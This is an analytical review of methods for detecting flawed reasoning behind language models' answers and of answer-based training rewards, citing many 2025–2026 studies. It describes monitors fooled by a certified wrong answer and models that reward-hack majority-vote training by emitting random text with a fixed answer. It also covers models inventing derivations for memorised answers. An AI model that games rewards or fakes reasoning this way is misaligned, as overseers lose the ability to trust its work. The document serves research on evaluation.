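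Passing the check doesn't show that the wrong answer depended on that particular reasoning. After Ikram and colleagues filtered the solutions and removed repeated misconceptions, 52.6 percent of the remaining questions had at least two misconceptions that led to the same wrong answer. None of these misconceptions was necessary, because any of the others could also produce that answer.

The result also depends on the model that continues the solution. The table shows how three models finished flawed solutions from the same test set. The researchers gave the first two models a few worked examples and trained the third for the task.

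| Model | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.7% | 70.7% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer in most cases despite explicit instructions to preserve the mistakes. When a model this capable still answers correctly after an error is planted in its written reasoning, that is weak evidence that it ignores the reasoning, because it may have noticed the error and repaired it. The percentages don't show whether the model repaired the error or solved the problem afresh, so telling these apart requires reading the continuation.

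### Flawed reasoning planted in reasoning models

In *RFEval*, a benchmark from February 2026, Han, Lee and Do take into account the text a model writes after flawed reasoning is planted in its thinking. They had OpenAI's o3 write the flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They placed it at the start of a reasoning model's thinking, let the model continue, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. They used only cases in which the planted reasoning supported a different conclusion from the model's original one, since otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

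The model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. In the undisturbed run, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains any change of direction.
2. The same is true of the disturbed run, including any departure from the planted reasoning.
3. The planted reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, its final answer, or both.

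Across twelve open models, 49.7 percent of cases failed at least one condition. Most failures came from inconsistency in the disturbed run. A typical example is silent correction, in which the model abandons the planted reasoning without identifying its error.

These conditions separate the silent correction in the egg problem from the open one, but they don't classify the open one well. A model that writes "Wait, 16 − 3 − 4 is 9" and returns to 18 has explained its change of direction, so it meets the second condition. But its conclusion and answer are the same as in the undisturbed run, so it fails the third and counts as unfaithful, even though openly correcting a planted error is arguably the best possible response. Failures of the third condition were less common than inconsistency, so they don't account for most of the 49.7 percent, but a model that openly corrects many errors would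 get an undeservedly low score. Reporting consistency separately would avoid this.

Models met all three conditions in 70 percent of legal cases, but in only 28 percent of mathematics cases and 24 percent of coding cases. Han and colleagues attribute this difference to the tasks. A legal question often allows several defensible arguments, but after an error in mathematics or code, the model must change course to reach the right result, and it often does so without mentioning it.

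The quality of the planted reasoning may also have contributed. Human reviewers checked a small sample and approved the planted reasoning in all 20 judgments on legal cases, but in only 15 of 20 on mathematics and 13 of 20 on code. They rejected reasoning that was incoherent, had an obvious flaw or did not clearly lead to one wrong answer, and a model may abandon such reasoning more easily.

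## Which further checks catch what a match misses?

Comparing two final answers can't catch a wrong answer that the model keeps reproducing, and nobody has shown that it can catch flawed reasoning behind a correct one. Checks for these failures need more than the two answers. Some compare the steps of several reasoning chains or have another model grade them. Others change the problem or require a formal proof.

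### Comparing the steps of several chains

RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation) extends the idea of self-consistency from answers to intermediate claims. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it for reasoning models. The model writes a main chain by greedy decoding and samples five more. A small extraction model shortens each chain to the steps that its answer needs, and a classifier estimates the probability that each step of the main chain contradicts each sampled chain. The score for reasoning consistency averages these probabilities:

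S_CC = Σⱼ wⱼ · (1/N) · Σᵢ δ(cⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here cⱼ is step j of the main chain, Cᵢ is one of the N sampled chains, and δ is the probability of a contradiction. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for steps that matter more to the answer. Suppose the main chain for the egg problem has 13 eggs remaining and Janet earning $26, while three of the five sampled chains have 9 eggs and $18. If the classifier gives a δ of 1 for both steps against those three chains and 0 against the other two, S_CC is 0.6.

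RACE adds three other scores to this one:

S_RACE = S_AA + S_CA + S_CC + S_Coh

S_AA measures how much the sampled answers vary, and S_CA measures how poorly the main chain predicts those answers. S_Coh is the share of names and other entities in the full chain that the shortened chain leaves out. A high total of the three scores suggests that the main answer is wrong.

RACE had the highest AUROC of the methods tested in 23 of 24 combinations of six reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. SINdex, the method behind S_AA, looks only at answers. RACE's AUROC was higher than SINdex's by a median of about 0.037, so the steps added some information, but not a lot. Shortening the chains made a larger difference. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, S_CC alone had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, while a similar comparison of the full chains reached only 0.58 to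 0.66.

As in the tests of the tuned composite of Ruan and colleagues, the positive cases here are wrong answers, so the figures don't show whether RACE finds flawed reasoning behind correct answers. One of the paper's examples suggests that it sometimes could. Three of four sampled answers name New York City, but the reasoning chains reach it by different routes and make unsupported claims.

Even then, the check can catch a flaw only if the flaw produces a contradiction. The claim "13 eggs remain" contradicts "9 eggs remain", but the flawed step "16 + 2 = 18" is correct arithmetic, so it contradicts nothing in a sound chain.

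Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, aim directly at flawed-but-correct solutions, which they call silent failures. Their score, RAFS, combines four components between 0 and 1:

RAFS = 100 · P^w₁ · S^w₂ · C^w₃ · D^w₄

P is how valid a grader judges the steps to be, and S is how well the chain supports the answer. C is the agreement among 16 sampled answers, and D is the similarity among the chains that reach the most common answer. The weights add up to 1, and the full formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Because RAFS multiplies the components, one low value reduces the score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. With equal weights, components of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a RAFS of 52, while their ordinary average would be 70.

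Part of the evidence for S comes from an experiment like those in the previous section, in which software changes one important step and tests whether the answer moves in the predicted direction. However, a sound chain for an easy problem could get a low S, because answers to easy problems can be less sensitive to such changes. In tests of several kinds of planted error, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that numerical errors carried through to the answer up to 16 times as often on harder tasks as on easier ones.

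The paper's example of a silent failure is a question about the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The chain calculates 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct answer, $15. The grader should catch both errors. The experiment may miss them, because correcting the subtraction to 15 and keeping the adjustment would change the answer to $20, and an answer that follows the edited step counts in the chain's favor.

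Shukla and colleagues had run neither their pilot nor their main study when they published the score, so no results show how well it works. They estimate that it takes 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a single solution. It would also often return no verdict, because it needs at least two usable edits. If each of three attempted edits had a 55 percent chance of passing the quality checks, 42.5 percent of the chains would have too few.

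Comparisons of this kind cannot detect a false step that all the chains share. If a model strikes out the sixes in 16/64 every time, no chain contradicts another, and C and D are both close to 1. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that a shared misconception can produce high agreement. When that happens, their score depends on the grader.

### Grading the steps

A step grader reads one chain and checks whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, so it can catch an error that appears in every chain. The grader may be a language model prompted for the task or a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps.

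In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well graders detect flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. They made 1,001 flawed solutions to grade-school and competition problems that kept the correct final answers. In some, they removed an essential step, shuffled the steps or deleted a premise from the question. In others, a model replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. The table gives five of the results and the result for 195 people who graded easier problems from the same collection.

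| Grader | Flawed solutions detected |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |

All nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems, so the gap between solving and grading was about 73 percentage points for o1, compared with 6 for people. The models also detected at least 97.4 percent of flawed solutions whose answers were wrong, so their difficulty was specific to flawed solutions with correct answers.

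Part of the gap depends on what counts as a flaw. In one solution, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip has 40 miles left after his first stop. The solution then gives the distance between his two stops as 25 miles, without showing the step that subtracts the 15 miles after the second stop. DeepSeek-R1 called this omission minor and gave full marks, as some teachers might. People did little better than chance on solutions with missing steps. But the grading instructions listed logical leaps as errors, so the models also failed to apply the standard they were given.

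Models built for grading did no better. Three process reward models and one other specialized grader detected between 41.6 and 67.8 percent of the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the way developers label the training data may be partly responsible. Software often scores a step by estimating the share of continuations from it that reach the reference answer, which Bachmann and colleagues call potential. If the model writing the continuations corrects a bad step, that step still gets a good score, and the grader may learn to overlook such steps. Sun and colleagues don't test this explanation.

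It does test whether the correct answer affects the verdict. For each of four open models, the researchers took flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted and raised the final answer by one, without changing the steps. The models then changed their verdicts on 50.5 to 87.3 percent of the solutions. A wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, but the steps were just as flawed before the change, so the models had evidently relied on the answer when they accepted the solutions.

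### When the grader knows the answer

Researchers often give a grader the reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how this affects grading, using 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and a separate panel of language models labeled the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. By these labels, 130 solutions were correct and free of errors, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had correct answers but a false step.

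Eight models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, acted as monitors and looked for errors with and without the reference answer. When they had it, the instructions certified the answer as correct and warned that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Knowing the answer raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the sound ones that it passes.)

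Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share the monitors flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with correct answers and false steps, the average share flagged fell from about 52 to 44 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the study gives no evidence of improvement but doesn't establish a decline.

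Balanced accuracy can be misleading here. A program that flagged a solution whenever its answer differed from the reference answer, without reading any reasoning, would score 0.888, well above the monitors' average. But it would miss all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers and couldn't locate an error in any of the others. The monitors named the exact first false step in only 26.1 percent of the erroneous solutions when they didn't have the answer and 37.9 percent when they did.

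Most of the 24 errors were minor. Eight belonged to an exploratory attempt or were repaired later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two solutions rested on a false argument. In one, a model had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, about 16 percent contained a false step and about 1 percent depended on one. A monitor that missed most of these errors would rarely have misled someone relying on the main argument.

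In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept each wrong solution unchanged but presented its own wrong answer as the certified one. Seven monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had identified the exact first false step. The same monitor passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the wrong answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

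When grading is combined with a final-answer match, telling the grader that an answer reappeared on regeneration might also make it more lenient, although nobody seems to have tested this. Keeping the match result from the grader is safer.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) checks a solution by having a second model carry it out without seeing the problem or the answer. The first model writes its solution as a list of operations, leaving out intermediate values and the final answer. The second model follows the list, using calculators and similar tools, and the solution passes if the result equals the reference answer. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the second model recovered 95.4 percent of the correct answers on MATH but only 38.5 percent on HotpotQA, where the steps depend on facts that the list doesn't contain.

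This procedure should catch a chain that jumps to a remembered or guessed answer, because no operation in the list produces that answer. It could also be used on new questions if the result were compared with the original answer instead of a reference answer. But it can miss an invalid operation that gives the right answer. For example, the instruction "strike out the digit that both numbers share" is easy to carry out on 16/64, and it gives the correct value, 1/4.

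The grader should preferably not be the model that wrote the chain. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce material with a certain property and later judge whether it had that property. One task was to write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong justification. Models that agreed more with their own earlier output also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-validated collection. Ten models are a small sample, and the association doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does suggest that a model's approval of its own reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Shukla and colleagues go further and require a grader from another model family.

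### Changing the problem

A false rule that happens to give the right answer for one set of numbers will usually fail for another. For example, striking out the shared digit works for 16/64 but gives the wrong answer for almost any other numbers, such as 12/24.

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, applied this idea to problems from American mathematics contests. They replaced constants with variables, worked out a formula for the answer by hand, and generated up to five versions of each problem. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. Replacing each 1 with *a* makes the area 8*a*², so the correct answer for *a* = 2 is 32. A model that remembers the answer 8 fails, and so does one that uses the false rule 8*a*, which gives 16.

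The table shows how four models did on problems from the 2023 AMC, a high-school contest.

| Model | Original problems | Average over new versions | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

Yao and colleagues emphasize the last column, where a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every version. Part of the drop in that column comes from this requirement and would occur even if the new numbers made nothing harder. For example, a model with an independent 74 percent chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 22 percent of the time. The average over versions better measures how much changing the numbers hurt performance.

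The paper also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, fell by an average of 47.9 percent on this contest. That figure equals the average for all six 7-billion-parameter models, including Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a base model without such training. The other five fell by an average of 38.5 percent when every version had to be correct. Their average accuracy fell by a mean of only 10.5 percent, with drops ranging from 2.6 percent to 17 percent.

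Altered problems can also reveal answers that a model has memorized. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known logic puzzles. The best were nearly perfect on the familiar versions but did much worse after small changes, often because they repeated the solution to the original puzzle. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems so that the model must find a different quantity. In one example, a model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, then wrote that the quantity couldn't be negative and invented a calculation that led to 20, the answer to the original problem. A model gave the original answer more often on older benchmarks, which it is more likely to have seen in training.

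These tests can catch a memorized answer, which repetition can't do because the answer can match every time the model regenerates a chain. But the model writes a new chain for each altered problem, and it may strike out digits in 16/64 but divide properly in 12/24. The test is then evidence about the model's general ability but doesn't check the original chain. Checking that chain requires applying its steps to the new numbers. Yang does something similar by recording how often each step still works on altered versions of a problem.

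The second limit is that some flaws don't depend on the numbers. A proof that assumes an unproved but true statement will give the correct answer in every version of the problem. Someone also has to know the correct answer to each altered problem, which is easy for a contest problem with a formula but difficult for a new research question.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about whether a step is convincing. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a precise statement and a proof of it. A small core program called the kernel then verifies that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The proof fails if it skips something the kernel needs or uses a false rule. Nobody could prove a general rule for striking out shared digits, for example, because such a rule has counterexamples.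 (Lean does allow an author to fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which triggers only a warning. Software that relies on Lean has to reject such proofs, as well as any that add axioms of their own.)

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. Lean will accept a proof that (16 − 3) × 2 = 26, since the arithmetic is correct, but this statement leaves out the eggs that Janet uses for baking. If a model misreads a question in the same way every time, it may carry the misreading into the formal statement and then produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

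Other mismatches are harder to notice. Lean normally treats numerals as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) unless the author specifies another type. Dividing natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so 12/24 and 1/4 both equal 0, and Lean accepts 12/24 = 1/4 as a theorem. If the author specifies rational numbers, the same statement is false and has no proof. A reader who knows only ordinary arithmetic cannot tell from the equation which version the kernel checked.

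People can look for such problems by testing the definitions on simple cases, or by having two people formalize the question separately and proving that their statements are equivalent. Someone who understands both the question and Lean's definitions still has to read the statement. Reading it is usually much less work than reading the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer.

A formal proof also supports only the reasoning it contains. Suppose a model strikes out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 and then has to translate its solution into Lean. It may write a standard proof that the two fractions are equal. The answer is now certain, but the original reasoning is still invalid. To test that reasoning, the translation would have to keep every step, including the bad ones. Many questions can't be formalized at all, because their answers depend on facts about the world or on how ordinary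 language is interpreted.

### Costs, and the match as a first filter

The table compares the checks by the failures they can catch. It includes the edited-step tests from the previous section because they are the only established checks of whether the written steps produced the answer.

| Check | Unstable answer | Stable wrong answer | Flawed-but-correct solution | Unfaithful explanation | Relative cost |
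|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer match | Yes, if repeated | No | Not established | No | About a quarter of a chain when three quarters are kept |
| Comparing steps (RACE) | Yes | Only if other chains contradict its steps | Only if other chains contradict its steps | No | Six chains instead of one, though only 49% more time when run in parallel |
| RAFS | By design | Depends on its grader | Depends on its grader | Partly, by design | An estimated 12 to 25 times the tokens of one solution |
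| Step grading | No | Often | Sometimes | No | One reading of the chain per grader, possibly longer than solving the problem |
| Changed problem | Partly | Often, if the correct answers are known | If the flaw depends on what changed | No | Several new chains and a correct answer for each version |
| Formal proof | No | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes, if the proof follows the original steps | No | Usually the highest, including a human reading of the statement |
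| Editing a step | No | No | No | Partly | One continuation per edit |

Matching takes less compute than grading, so it is useful as a first filter when a model produces many candidate answers and most of them are wrong. At the rates given earlier for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, about 371 of 1,000 answers would match. Sending only those to a step grader would avoid 629 gradings and raise the share of correct answers among the graded chains from 34 to 60 percent. The matching would use about as many tokens as generating 250 new chains. By comparison, Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models used more tokens to grade flawed solutions with correct answers than to solve the problems. The filter would discard 115 of the 338 correct answers, which is acceptable only if enough correct answers remain.

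The filter saves much less on AIME, where the same model is usually right. About 884 of 1,000 answers would match, so using the same 250 chains' worth of tokens would avoid only 116 gradings. The match is more useful there for deciding which answers to examine first, starting with the mismatches, which are much more likely to be wrong. In both cases, a match doesn't justify skipping the grader when someone intends to rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

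## What happens when models are trained on matching answers?

Developers can use a match between answers as a training reward as well as a check. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each question and a program gives each solution a reward. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call the difference between a solution's reward and the average for its question its advantage. (Some methods also divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards.)

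The program may compare each answer with the reference answer, or with the model's own most frequent answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers the egg problem four times, giving 26 three times and 18 once:

| Answer | Reward for matching the reference answer | Advantage | Reward for matching the majority answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (three times) | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.25 |
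| 18 (once) | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

With the majority reward, training makes the wrong answer more likely, so that answer will probably win the next vote on this question by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that, on a single question, this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Rewarding only a final-answer match would carry a similar risk, because a chain that reproduces 26 receives a reward of 1.

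### Gains and collapse with majority rewards

Majority rewards often work well for a while. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. The model's peak accuracy on separate contest problems was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, this peak matched the one reached by training with reference answers.

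The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 contest problems. Accuracy there peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75 percent of the final level reached with reference answers, and then collapsed as the majority reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because all the answers to each question agree. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse, and *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on MATH.

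During such a collapse, a model's reasoning can still reach the correct result even when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two outputs from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority training on science questions. One question asks for a sugar solution of a given concentration and the other for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model reached the correct results in its reasoning, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. All its samples agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.

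Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of questions with reference answers to find the peak. Majority training therefore still needs some reference answers, though far fewer.

### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

The egg example considers one question alone, but a training step combines many questions into a single update of the model's parameters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own samples accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update was still expected to make the correct answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

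Their explanation is that errors on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the useful signals share a direction and add up. If a program flips each correct-or-wrong label independently with probability ε, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size but keeps its direction. Flipping 30 percent of the labels this way would therefore leave an update 40 percent as large, and the measured direction did stay the same. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share by one rule, choosing the longest correct and shortest wrong solutions, the update no longer pointed in the original direction.

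If this account is right, training should go wrong when many questions share an error, such as a common misconception or a habit of answering 0 to everything. Even without a collapse, the two kinds of update agree only at individual steps. Over a full run, the model that Wilson and colleagues trained with reference answers still performed better in the end.

The cancellation argument doesn't explain every success. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a model trained on only 32 problems, chosen so that nearly all its initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the reference answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. Errors have little chance to cancel when so few problems are repeated so often. The model may have learned something useful that doesn't depend on the answers being right, such as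 how to finish a solution in the expected format.

### A stability bonus for correct answers

Ruan and colleagues avoid rewarding stable wrong answers by using the reference answer as a gate. Their reward for a solution is

r = I(the answer is correct) · (1.5 + w · S)

where S is the composite BMC score, usually between 0 and 1, and the weight w rises from 0.5 to 1.0 during training. A wrong answer gets 0 even if the model rebuilds it perfectly. A correct answer gets at least 1.5, plus a bonus for stability. The gradual increase in w is meant to let the model look for correct solutions before the bonus narrows its search.

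They trained LLaDA with this reward and compared it with training that rewarded only correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for three output lengths, first without the bonus and then with it. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Benchmark | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.5 → 78.3 | 82.9 → 85.4 | 83.5 → 85.8 |
| MATH | 32.6 → 36.6 | 35.8 → 40.2 | 37.2 → 41.6 |
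| ARC-Challenge | 83.1 → 85.5 | 83.5 → 85.9 | 82.2 → 85.2 |
| GPQA | 36.2 → 36.4 | 35.0 → 33.5 | 30.8 → 34.4 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was GPQA at 256 tokens, where it fell from 35.0 to 33.5 percent. That is a difference of about seven questions if the test used the same 448 questions as another of the paper's experiments, so it could easily be chance. The gain on MATH at 512 tokens, from 37.2 to 41.6 percent, is more convincing because the gains at the other two lengths are about as large. The results don't include margins of error, though.

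Ruan and colleagues say that the bonus filters out unstable reasoning chains that reach the right answer by accident. But after training they measured only the accuracy of the final answers, not the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy could have risen whether the number of solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning fell, stayed the same or rose.

The size of the bonus also gives some reason for doubt. In one of the paper's examples of flawed reasoning, the model writes "5 − 12 = 5/3 = 2" to reach the correct answer, and the solution has a BMC score of 0.545. With w at its maximum, this solution would receive a reward of 2.05, compared with 2.48 for a very stable correct solution with a score of 0.979 and 0 for a wrong one. If training compares each reward with the average for the question, and all the other correct solutions receive 2.48, the flawed solution would be below average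 only when fewer than about 18 percent of the answers were wrong. On harder questions, where more answers are wrong, training would make the flawed solution more likely, though by less than it would a stable one.

A model may also be able to earn the bonus without reasoning better. It could use predictable wording, which is easier to rebuild, or repeat its answer many times so that at least one copy is more likely to stay unmasked. Nobody seems to have checked whether training encourages either behavior.

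### Do answer-only rewards favor sound reasoning?

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* argues that rewarding only the final answer reinforces solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. If a model recalls an answer and writes a flawed derivation for it, the solution earns the same reward as a proper derivation, so training strengthens the shortcut.

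Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such rewards favor valid reasoning on average, even though the program never looks at it. Let p be the share of a model's chains that are valid. Let α be the probability that a valid chain ends in the correct answer, and β the probability that an invalid one does. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β, and subtracting it from α and from β gives the average advantages:

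valid chains: (1 − p)(α − β)

invalid chains: −p(α − β)

(Wen and colleagues divide both by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs.) If α is greater than β, valid chains have a positive average advantage and invalid ones a negative one, so training should make valid reasoning more common. For example, if p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the average advantages are +0.49 and −0.21.

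The argument requires α to be greater than β. If flawed chains reach the correct answer as often as valid ones, both averages are zero and the reward doesn't favor valid reasoning. Striking out the sixes in 16/64, for instance, always gives the correct answer, 1/4. If flawed chains reached the correct answer more often than valid ones, training would favor them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement can fail when a bias from earlier training happens to produce correct answers, in which case training may reinforce incorrect reasoning.

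Even when the condition holds, training can reward a shortcut although it penalizes invalid chains on average. Suppose that on some question 30 percent of a model's chains are valid, 10 percent recall the answer and invent a derivation, and 60 percent have flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. The first two groups always give the right answer, so α is 1 and β is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. Invalid chains have a negative average advantage, as the theorem predicts. But the average reward is 0.4, so each chain that recalls the answer has an advantage of +0.6, the same as a valid chain.

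If training increases both kinds of chain with correct answers in proportion until no wrong answers remain, 75 percent of the chains will be valid and 25 percent will rely on recall. Valid reasoning becomes much more common, as Wen and colleagues predict, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at a quarter. Wen and colleagues also expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between α and β. In this example, β rises to 1 and the gap closes, so the reward no longer favors valid reasoning over flawed reasoning.

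Training on many questions should eliminate some shortcuts that would be rewarded on a single question. For example, striking out shared digits gives the right answer for 16/64 but not for 12/24, so training on both should discourage the rule. Recalling answers is harder to eliminate because each recalled answer is correct for its own question.

### Measuring the effect with CoT-Pass@K

Pass@K (the same measure as Pass@N) counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. Reinforcement learning usually improves Pass@1, but the original model often catches up when both models get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only makes existing solutions more likely. Wen and colleagues suspected that the original model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning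 and its answer are correct.

Suppose a model makes G attempts, of which D have correct reasoning and a correct answer. The number of ways to choose K attempts from G is C(G, K), and

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

Consider a problem where three of four attempts have the correct answer, but only one of those three also has correct reasoning. Every pair of attempts includes a correct answer, so Pass@2 is 1. Only three of the six possible pairs include the attempt with correct reasoning, so CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

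The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with answer-only rewards. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, although the original model caught up on ordinary Pass@K. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on a benchmark with many physics problems. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. The researchers confirmed some of its verdicts by hand on the hardest problems. Still, models often overlook flaws when the answer is correct, so the absolute scores may be too high.

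They also repeated the DAPO training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose steadily, which is good evidence that answer-only rewards can improve reasoning. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still had flawed reasoning. On harder questions, the share of correct answers grew faster than the share of those answers with correct reasoning.

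### Rewarding the solution with rubrics

*Curing "Miracle Steps"* proposes rewarding the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point rubric for each problem that has to accept any valid method. A typical rubric might give 1 point for a suitable strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying the necessary facts, and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. A smaller model learns to score solutions with the rubric, and that score replaces the answer-only reward.

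The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, one with answer-only rewards and one with rubric rewards. On AIME 2024, they measured the probability that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. It was 26.7 percent for the answer-only model and 62.6 percent for the rubric model, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. A lenient judge could inflate both figures, since wrongly accepting one of the 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count. But human annotators found flaws in 8 of 218 solutions that Gemini had accepted from the answer-only model and in 1 of 253 from the rubric model, so leniency probably doesn't explain the difference.

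The mix of flaws also changed. Miracle steps, or unexplained jumps to a correct result, fell from 175 to 50 cases, and failures to check the conditions of an operation fell from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions having more room for small slips. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, so they may understate the flaws of the model trained to earn such scores.

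The human labels show a smaller change in the reasoning behind correct answers. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 153 of the rubric model's 457 correct answers, or 33 percent, compared with the 38 percent reported earlier for the answer-only model. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The rubric model did produce more correct answers with sound reasoning, 304 compared with 251.

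The experiment therefore supports using rubric rewards to get more sound solutions. It is weaker evidence that answer-only rewards make reasoning worse, because it compares the two trained models with each other and not with the model before training. The rubric model also benefited indirectly from Gemini's knowledge, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate this benefit from the effect of the rubrics.

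### Combining answers with step scores

Another approach keeps the answer-only reward but filters the solutions the model learns from. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a process reward model to score the steps of each solution. Their method, PROF, ranks correct and wrong solutions separately. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores, and either the lowest-scoring wrong solutions or a random selection of them.

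Adding the step scores directly to the reward led to lower accuracy than answer-only training. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 47.3 percent for the combined reward, 49.9 percent for the answer-only reward and 51.7 percent for the better version of PROF.

Ye and colleagues also had a Claude model check for flawed reasoning before and after training. Before training, 26.3 percent of the model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the half of the correct solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.9 percent of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would remove about 50 percent. By these figures, about 18 percent of the remaining correct solutions were still flawed.

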